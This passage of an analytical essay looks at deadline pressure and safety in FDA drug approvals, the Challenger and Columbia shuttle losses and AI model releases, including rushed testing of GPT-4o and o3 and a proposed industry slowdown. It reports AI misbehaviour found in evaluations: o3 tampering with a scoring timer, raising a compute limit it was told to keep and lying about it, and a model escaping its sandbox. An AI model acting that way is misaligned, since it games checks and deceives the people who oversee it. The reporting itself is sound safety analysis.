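Hurry may do the most damage to the last stage of the work. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that the deadlines led to a rush to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about doses and dangers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines went before a committee of outside advisers less often than earlier drugs. AI companies also leave some late-stage work until near the end, including the final choice of filters and writing the system card.

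The December finding is the more convincing of the two. It concerns a milder kind of harm, but it draws on thousands of approvals and on dates that nobody chose for medical reasons. A reader can reasonably accept that rushing reduces safety somewhat while doubting that it multiplies the odds of a withdrawal by six or seven.

Regulators still have reason to limit review times, because waiting harms patients who need a drug. Cohen and colleagues could not count the people whom faster approval helped. They roughly estimated that the December rush caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, though the estimate depends on a chain of assumptions. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the 2008 study was a reason to look at other ways to balance speed and care, not to abandon the deadlines. The FDA began to apply them less strictly that spring.

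### Challenger: the evening before the launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped from one of the two booster rockets through a joint that rubber rings called O-rings should have sealed. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the temperature had fallen below freezing overnight.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, heard the forecast on the afternoon of 27 January. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (12°C), and more gas had leaked past the O-rings on that flight than on any other. The engineers had a few hours to prepare their case.

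At 8:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol joined a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers went through their charts, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes two weaknesses in the charts: Thiokol had used the same data to support earlier launches, and gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data did not show cold to be the cause. He also objected that the eve of a launch was a poor time to invent new launch commit criteria, the written conditions for going ahead. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said the recommendation was appalling but that NASA would not launch against it.

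Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch without giving the engineers a vote.

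At about 11 p.m., a Thiokol vice president, Joe Kilminster, read out the new recommendation, which described the evidence on temperature as inconclusive. NASA asked for it in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it. In Florida, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay. Nobody told the officials with the final say that the engineers had objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) considered it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

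At an ordinary launch review, a contractor had to show that its equipment was fit to fly. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that this time the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. McDonald likewise testified that NASA found the recommendation unacceptable and asked for more data to show that temperature was a serious concern, although the launch would be far outside anyone's experience and some of the data already pointed to a problem. With so few cold flights, nobody could have proved either case by midnight, so whichever side had to supply the proof was going to lose.

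A simple comparison of flights with and without O-ring damage would have helped the engineers. They discussed only the flights with damage, and among those, temperature did not seem to matter much. The Commission later added the undamaged flights. The rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Thiokol and NASA had these records on the night of the teleconference, but nobody thought to compare them this way.

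### Schedule pressure or accepted damage?

The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter of its report to pressures on the system. NASA had promised Congress and its customers a cheap, frequent service and planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but it flew only nine missions in 1985. To keep up, staff took parts from one shuttle to repair another, and crews had less and less time to train. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer. It found no evidence that the White House had demanded a launch on that day.

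The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The original design was meant to keep hot gas from reaching the O-rings, but gas damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, decided the joint still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. They did the same each time more damage appeared, until damage that would once have stopped a launch had become normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". On this account, NASA's managers broke no rules on the night of the teleconference. They asked for their usual numerical evidence, and the engineers did not have it.

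Vaughan's account explains why sensible people on both sides of the call could think the risk ordinary. It also fits with NASA having already postponed the launch several times, most recently that same morning, so the date could be moved. The deadline still mattered, because years of flying with damaged rings had left the engineers without a clear limit to point to, and the schedule left them only one evening to find one. With another day, somebody might have plotted the undamaged flights. The weather would also have been warmer, and Thiokol had asked only for a warmer launch.

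Vaughan's point is more uncomfortable for AI companies, because a later launch date would not fix the problem she describes. If a company has released three models that sometimes deceived their testers, and nothing terrible followed, its staff may come to treat the same result in a fourth model as routine, however much time they have to review it.

### Columbia and a date more than a year away

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, and this time the deadline was far off. NASA had until 19 February 2004 to launch Node 2 on a shuttle, a module that would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station. The station had gone far over budget, and the date was a test of whether NASA could keep its promises. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to that date.

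In October 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck one of the boosters. Managers could have classed this as an "in-flight anomaly", which they would have had to resolve before flying again. They ordered a study instead, and its due date slipped until after the next two launches. The second was Columbia's, on 16 January 2003. Foam hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

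The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, thought that schedule pressure might have begun to influence managers, including in how they handled the foam strike in October 2002. It did not blame the accident on the date alone. Each time NASA tightened the schedule, it added a little risk, and managers lost sight of the total. The Board also found that, seventeen years after Challenger, engineers again had to prove that a situation was unsafe.

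A deadline can therefore distort decisions long before it arrives. The schedule had so little slack that every serious investigation threatened a milestone the whole agency was watching. An AI company that has promised investors a new model by the end of the year may face the same problem in March, when a strange test result requires three weeks of unplanned work.

### Go fever

People in spaceflight call the urge to launch despite warning signs "go fever". Aviation researchers use the term "plan continuation" for the tendency to stick with a plan after the conditions that justified it have changed.

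Some of the best evidence comes from a 1999 study in which Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined airliners that met thunderstorms while approaching Dallas/Fort Worth. In nearly 2,000 encounters, pilots flew through the storm rather than around it about two-thirds of the time. They were more likely to fly through if they were close to the airport, following another aircraft or more than 15 minutes late. The crews were trained and had clear rules. Almost all of them landed safely, which probably made the next storm look less dangerous.

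In the last week before a launch, an AI company is often like a pilot who is running late and close to the runway, with another aircraft just ahead. It has briefed reporters, prepared its servers and perhaps watched a rival release something similar. None of this affects whether the model is safe, but it all makes stopping feel harder. One way to correct for this is to ask whether the company would choose the same date today if it had the same test results but had announced nothing.

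### From drugs and shuttles to AI models

The cases differ in whether anyone can undo the decision. Once the shuttle's boosters had ignited, nobody could shut them down. The FDA can have a drug withdrawn, but usually only after it has harmed enough patients for somebody to notice. If an AI company runs a model on its own servers, it can often restore the earlier version within hours, but it cannot undo harm done in the meantime, such as a theft the model helped someone carry out. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and run it with or without the safeguards.

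Publishing a model's weights, like igniting a rocket's boosters, can't be undone, so a deadline is a much worse reason for doing it than for opening a service that the company can close again. Cohen and colleagues proposed that regulators review drugs approved in a year-end rush once more in early January, before they go on sale. Similarly, if an AI company has launched a model under pressure but can still withdraw it, the company could set a date, a week or two later, for staff who did not work on the launch to look at the evidence again and decide whether to keep the model available.

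Nobody knows how much more often AI models cause harm when companies release them against a deadline. The drug studies needed hundreds of comparable products, a known deadline for each and a public register of later harms, and experts still disagree about the result. AI companies make too few major releases for a similar study. They also set and move their launch dates in private, test each model differently, and often cannot tell which model, if any, contributed to a given harm. The selection objection is also harder to answer, because outsiders seldom know how worried the testers were. Researchers could start to compare releases if companies recorded the planned launch date, the tests they cut short and the incidents that followed, though gathering enough cases would take a long time.

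## Finding out whose deadline it is and what delay would cost

Without such records, nobody can look up how much harm a given kind of deadline does, so a company has to examine each deadline as it arises. It has to find out where the date came from before working out how much testing it can do by then.

### Questions to ask about the date

The first question is who set the deadline. Staff often talk about a launch date as if it came from outside when a colleague chose it. A rival's launch date binds only the rival, and a company that responds in the same week chooses to do so. If nobody can name the person or document that fixed a date, it is probably a plan, which the company can change. OpenAI needed no outsider's agreement to change its timetable when it paused training in the summer of 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the pause came after an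 unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Someone should then write down what happens if the date passes, including what happens by default if no one has made a decision. The answer should be specific enough for a colleague to check, such as "the ministry signs with another supplier on Monday". "We lose momentum" is too vague to weigh against a safety problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that shows why the default matters. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its own deadline, the developer could go ahead. The developer would therefore gain from CAISI's delay, and the rule would be weak if CAISI were short-staffed.

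The loss from delay may grow a little each day or come all at once. A company that would earn money from a new model loses some of it each day it waits, while one that misses the closing date of a tender loses the whole contract and loses nothing more by waiting another month. A lead over a rival has features of both, since it shrinks gradually but matters most on the day the rival catches up. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its systems safe, but that it would have no such time if the two were level.

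It also matters who bears the loss. The company bears most of the cost of a delay, through lost sales, but much of the harm from a flawed model falls on customers or on people who have never used it. The person who argues hardest for the date may have a personal stake in it, such as a bonus or a promise to an investor.

The last question is who can move the date. A customer can extend a contract and an event's organisers can offer a later slot, but nobody will delay the opening of a stock exchange for one company's tests. Asking for more time usually takes little effort, and even a refusal helps if it comes with a reason. Asking the questions in this order saves work, because if the company set the date itself and nothing much happens when it passes, the staff can move it.

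### A worked example

If the deadline still stands after these questions, the company can weigh the downsides of waiting against the value of another day of tests. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If it does, each day of testing has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and the company fixes it once it is found. Releasing the model with the flaw would cost $2 billion, and each day of delay costs $10 million.

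value of the next day of tests = chance that the flaw is present × chance that a day of tests finds it × cost of releasing the flaw

The first day is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.20 × $2 billion = $20 million, twice what it costs. If the testers find nothing, the flaw becomes less likely, and the next day of tests is worth less. After n clean days:

chance that the flaw is present = (0.05 × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8ⁿ)

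| Clean days so far | Chance that the flaw is present | Value of the next day | Cost of the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | $20.0 million | $10 million |
| 1 | 4.0% | $16.2 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 3.3% | $13.0 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 2.6% | $10.5 million | $10 million |
| 4 | 2.1% | $8.4 million | $10 million |

Four days of testing are worth the cost, but a fifth is not. On average, the four days prevent $59 million of harm and cost $39 million. The average cost is slightly below the $40 million cost of four full days because the testers sometimes find the flaw early and stop.

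The company would then release a model that still had a 2.1% chance of costing $2 billion. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can look for the error in the calculation. The $2 billion may be too low, there may be a faster test, or the harm may be one that nobody should average against lost sales, such as many deaths. The method suits losses that a company could survive and compensate for, but it is a poor guide to irreversible disasters.

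The result also depends heavily on the 5% starting chance of a flaw, which is the number people are least likely to know. Testing is worthwhile here as long as that chance is above 2.5%. At 2%, the company should release at once, and at 10% it should test for seven days. The 20% needs evidence too, and estimating it from test results is a separate statistical problem. Still, the exercise turns a quarrel over whether the company is ready into a disagreement about a particular number, and a tester may know something about that number that the chief executive doesn't.

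Now suppose the company would bear only a quarter of the $2 billion, with users and strangers bearing the rest. The first day of tests is then worth only $5 million to the company, so testing would lose it money. Even one day would pay only if the company thought the chance of a flaw was above 10%. Careful, honest staff who do their sums correctly would therefore release the model untested, even though four more days of tests would be worthwhile for everyone taken together. One remedy is to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Another is for whoever makes the decision to count the full loss, including the part other people would bear.

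The $10 million may need a similar correction. If a customer buys a rival's equally good model during the delay, the company loses a sale but the customer loses little. But if the new model is much better than anything else available, users may lose more than the company does.

### When missing the date costs everything at once

When delay causes a single large loss instead of a daily cost, the method changes as well as the numbers. For example, after two clean days of testing the same model, the company might have to release it tonight or lose a contract, which would cost $40 million. Delay has no daily cost before or after that.

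The company should give up the $40 million contract and test properly. The remaining 3.3% chance of a flaw represents $65 million of expected harm, and ten more days of tests would prevent about $58 million of it. Once the contract is lost, further days of delay cost nothing more, so the company should weigh the $40 million against all the testing it could do afterwards. A manager who counts only tomorrow's tests, which are worth $13 million, will mistakenly release tonight.

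The worst choice would be to miss the date by a day or two, because the company would lose the whole $40 million and get only a little more testing. In this example, a delay is worthwhile only if it lasts at least five days. When a loss falls all at once, it usually makes sense either to meet the date or to miss it by a wide margin.

A company can also face both kinds of loss at once. If each extra day still cost $10 million, further tests after those two clean days would be worth only about $3.5 million more than they cost. Avoiding the loss of even a fairly small contract would then justify releasing on time. So a manager who says "we can't miss Friday" may be right, but nobody can tell until someone separates what the company loses by missing Friday from what it loses with each day of delay anyway.

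### A laboratory race between two companies

In both examples, the loss from delay is a fixed number. When the deadline comes from a rival, the loss depends on what the rival does, and the rival may be watching for the same signs of haste.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds.

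Choosing Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe opponent, a player earned 2.4 units for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe opponent, the amounts were 2 and 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which players split if they tied.

The danger came at the finish. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, these rules give a player the following average earnings:

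| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Unsafe, opponent always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player Unsafe once, opponent always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always Safe, opponent always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Cutting corners all the time is ruinous when the risk is high, but doing it once is very profitable if the opponent never does, because a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize. A company may face a similar temptation to skip just one test so it can launch a day before a rival.

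Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting the data, that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But participants in the 90% group chose Unsafe often, and no less often than those in the 60% group. People's general taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern was that people copied their opponents. When the two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

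The evidence on falling behind, which gave the study its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often.

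Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge several limits. They found the main patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the patterns do not prove that one player's choice caused the next. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The race was short and had only two players. Only the player who took a risk could be harmed by it, whereas an AI company's mistake can hurt many other people. A real company also has lawyers, regulators and employees who might object, and it does not know its exact chance of disaster.

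The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often companies cut corners. It better supports the modest warning that a company may treat a rival's haste as a reason to hurry. This fits the earlier finding by Kocher and colleagues that hurried people gamble for a chance to end ahead. A company should check whether its rival is really hurrying, because a rumour that another laboratory has shortened its tests could start a race that neither wanted.

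### Can rivals remove the deadline together?

If each company hurries because the others do, they could all agree to slow down, and none would lose its place by delaying. The idea had supporters at the companies well before autumn 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules. An article in Lawfare noted that Anthropic also expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

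In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

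Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Likewise, in the worked example, if a day of tests has almost no chance of finding the flaw, a day of delay is worth almost nothing, however dangerous the flaw is.

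*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised the same day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Two days later, as quoted by Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, that it was worth its drawbacks, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He said that OpenAI now prepared a "safety case", a written argument that a step is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss certain safety matters, but Altman saw no need to wait for one.

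On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and triple damages.

Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for an exemption shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

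The main dispute is likely to be over whether there was an agreement. Rivals can legally decide on their own to slow down, even because they have seen another company do it, but they can't legally agree with each other to do so. Altman's reply could reflect either an independent decision or an agreement. A statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, helps the plaintiffs more. He said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety methods without agreeing how fast to improve their products.

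Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the damage to competition. Another article in Lawfare proposed that the US authorities promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. A year earlier, Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law could deter even clearly useful cooperation. A shared test for dangerous behaviour is easier to defend than a shared limit on progress, because a limit comes closer to what competition law exists to prevent.

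Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive wanted to limit the speed of a race Anthropic was winning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. These objections are a good reason to let someone other than the leading company set the pace, since a limit on everyone's progress tends to keep the leader in front, but they do not show that slowing down is wrong.

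A government could avoid much of the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, so that companies wouldn't need to make a deal. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the industry had signed a voluntary safety pact with the White House by early October. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself. Companies can also act alone. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

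None of this removes the deadline for someone who has to decide on a release this week. The company can delay its own model and explain why, in the hope that its rivals will feel less pressure. It should get legal advice before calling a rival to compare launch dates.

### The case for speed

People who want faster development can fairly object that the worked example leaves out most of the harm a delay would do. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model would save lives, the people who die during a delay are as real as those a flaw would harm, although nobody counts them. Nvidia's chief executive told a conference in September to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*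 (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so he had a commercial interest in speed, but that does not make the argument for speed wrong.

The benefits lost to delay are a stronger argument against slowing the whole industry than against holding one release. While a company tests its new model for another week, people can still use its old model and its rivals' models, so they lose only a week of the new model's improvements over those. Delaying all frontier AI development by a year could push back every later discovery by a year.

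A company that holds back its model alone may lose customers, researchers and influence to a less careful rival, which might leave the world with more dangerous AI. A joint slowdown protects participants from losing position to each other, but not to those who stay out. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone. Amodei also thinks a company can raise its rivals' safety standards more effectively when it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

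The argument that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead is worth considering, but every company in a race can make it, and they cannot all be more careful than their rivals. Anyone who uses it to defend a particular date should be able to name the rival, say what that rival does less carefully and explain how a week's delay would put it ahead. A company that leads by several months can spend a week on tests and still be ahead. If two companies are level, the week may matter, although a short delay rarely decides a race that lasts years.

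Release can also produce safety information. Millions of users try things that no tester would think of, so a company that keeps a model private for too long may learn about its faults more slowly. A limited release can provide much of this information at lower risk. Suppose the company in the worked example gives its model to 1% of its users, who would suffer 1% of the harm and whose use has a 40% chance each day of revealing the flaw. The first day is then worth $40 million and adds only about $1 million of expected harm, which is better than a day of laboratory testing.

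The example works only if the harm grows with the number of users, which may be roughly true of bad medical advice. But if the flaw would let one person steal the model or build a weapon, 1% of the users could do all the damage, and the company would have to find the flaw before anyone outside could use the model.

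## Launch dates that arrived before the safety tests were finished

Safety testers may get a model only days before its launch. In 2024, OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and in 2025 some testers of its o3 model had less time than that. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 before publishing any account of the model's safety tests. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had delayed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to investigate a late concern about biological weapons. Nobody has reported that a law, a contract or a stock exchange fixed any of these dates. The companies chose them while watching rivals or investors, and could have moved them.

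### GPT-4o (May 2024)

OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT that handled speech and images as well as text. They released it on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The conference is a plausible reason for the date, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The fullest account of the testing is a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished. It relies mainly on three people familiar with the matter and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who all spoke anonymously.

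GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Its tests were meant to find catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. If the risks looked high enough, the framework called for outside auditors and human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates.

The preparedness team knew in advance that time would be short. Its representative raised the problem in April with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing the tests so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. It also booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost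 of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

Testers fitted the GPT-4o evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before the testing began. An anonymous source said the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and had "basically failed at the process". The party mainly shows that nobody planned for the tests to stop the launch. It is weak evidence of recklessness, because the employees who complained also expected GPT-4o to pass.

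The fallback plan was a safeguard, because a bad result would have changed which model the public got. But it also protected the launch date, and it could work only if testers noticed the problem within the week and the Safety Advisory Group understood it in the time left.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The preparedness representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it.

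Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, so his remark is evidence about the company's habits rather than that week. The representative recalled the team saying, "Let's not do it again," and Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

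### o3 (April 2025)

Eleven months later, OpenAI was pushing to launch o3, a model designed for complex reasoning, within about a week. Cristina Criddle reported this in a Financial Times article, which Goldbach (2025) reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Criddle's sources were eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, including staff or testers who blamed the rush on competition from companies such as Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

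The testers compared their schedule with the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023 after giving testers six months. OpenAI had also promised a demanding kind of test, in which engineers fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) to learn how much harm a determined person could do with it. For example, they might train it on virology data and then test whether it could help make a virus spread more easily.

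Some testers had less than a week to test o3. OpenAI had also run only limited fine-tuning tests, on an older and less capable model, and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that without these tests AI companies could be underestimating the worst risks of their models. Another complaint was that testers evaluated "checkpoints", or snapshots of models that OpenAI then continued to improve. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated.

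OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. It said that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests, that it described its methods openly in its reports, and that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

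OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April. OpenAI wrote in the system card that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The card also describes testing by METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. METR spent 15 days on the two models, longer than the "days" in the Financial Times headline complaint, but it evaluated earlier checkpoints. The complaint that testers were given earlier versions therefore seems right for some of the testing and wrong for the rest.

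METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A score from a hurried test is therefore better read as a lower bound on a model's ability.

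The short tests still found cheating and deception. o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of METR's task attempts. In one task, to speed up a computation, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing the timer to record an implausibly quick result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model 100 credits of computing time and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and lied when an administrator asked about it. Neither organisation concluded that o3 posed a serious risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed both models below the High threshold in all three fields it tracked.

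In its tests, METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but warned that the model's outputs might not reveal it. More days of the same tests might not have helped, because METR thought reliable detection would probably require examining the model's internal reasoning.

The most direct evidence that testing needs a long time comes from a GPT-4 tester, who told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is one person's recollection, and the tester, who was anonymous, did not identify the capabilities or say how serious they were. GPT-4's testers also had fewer ready-made tests than later testers, so part of those two months may have gone into working out what to look for. A tester in 2025 might have found the same abilities in a week. But a more advanced model may have new abilities that nobody has a test for yet,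 and for those, the experience with GPT-4 is still a reason for caution.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025)

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, on a date it chose itself, and promoted the model as its most capable yet. Critics objected less to the testing than to the missing report on it. Google had made public commitments on AI safety at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* quotes pledges to report publicly on the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of Google's models, and on how the company had assessed their risks.

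Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the company's term for a system card. The model still had none on 9 April, when Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics considered this a breach of those commitments. Google published a card a week later, about three weeks after the launch.

Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Under this schedule, the March release was a preview, and the full account could wait for the finished product. But around the time the card came out, Google was also making the model widely available to American college students, as Fortune noted in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Such wide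 use makes Google's explanation less convincing, because calling a model a preview doesn't protect its users from any dangerous flaw it has.

The critics found the card inadequate. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said it gave too little information, too late, for anyone to verify Google's commitments. Thomas Woodside, who works on AI safety policy, noted that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Kevin Bankston, a policy expert, worried that one report per model family might leave out versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

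A longer report appeared in late June, but in August British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of a breach of trust (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). According to the same article, the card for Meta's Llama 4 was about as short as Google's original card.

This evidence shows that the report was late, but not that Google shortened its testing. Google may have tested the model thoroughly and then been slow to write up the results. But as Transformer argued, without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety tests. The report arrived in June, too late for anyone who had to decide in April whether to build a product on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

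### Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)

Anthropic's decision came before the launches of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the same companies were already hurrying to release models. In mid-February 2025, days before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Dario Amodei learned on Slack that senior members of the safety team were concerned that the model, without the right safeguards, could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion. This account comes from a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei, which Bloomberg Law also published as *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

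Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at that time sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model at level 2 might describe how to build a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a search engine. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. All of Anthropic's earlier models had been at level 2 or below. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned out to be at level 3, the company would have to strengthen its defences against theft and misuse. Until it did, it would have to weaken the model, block certain answers or keep it off the market.

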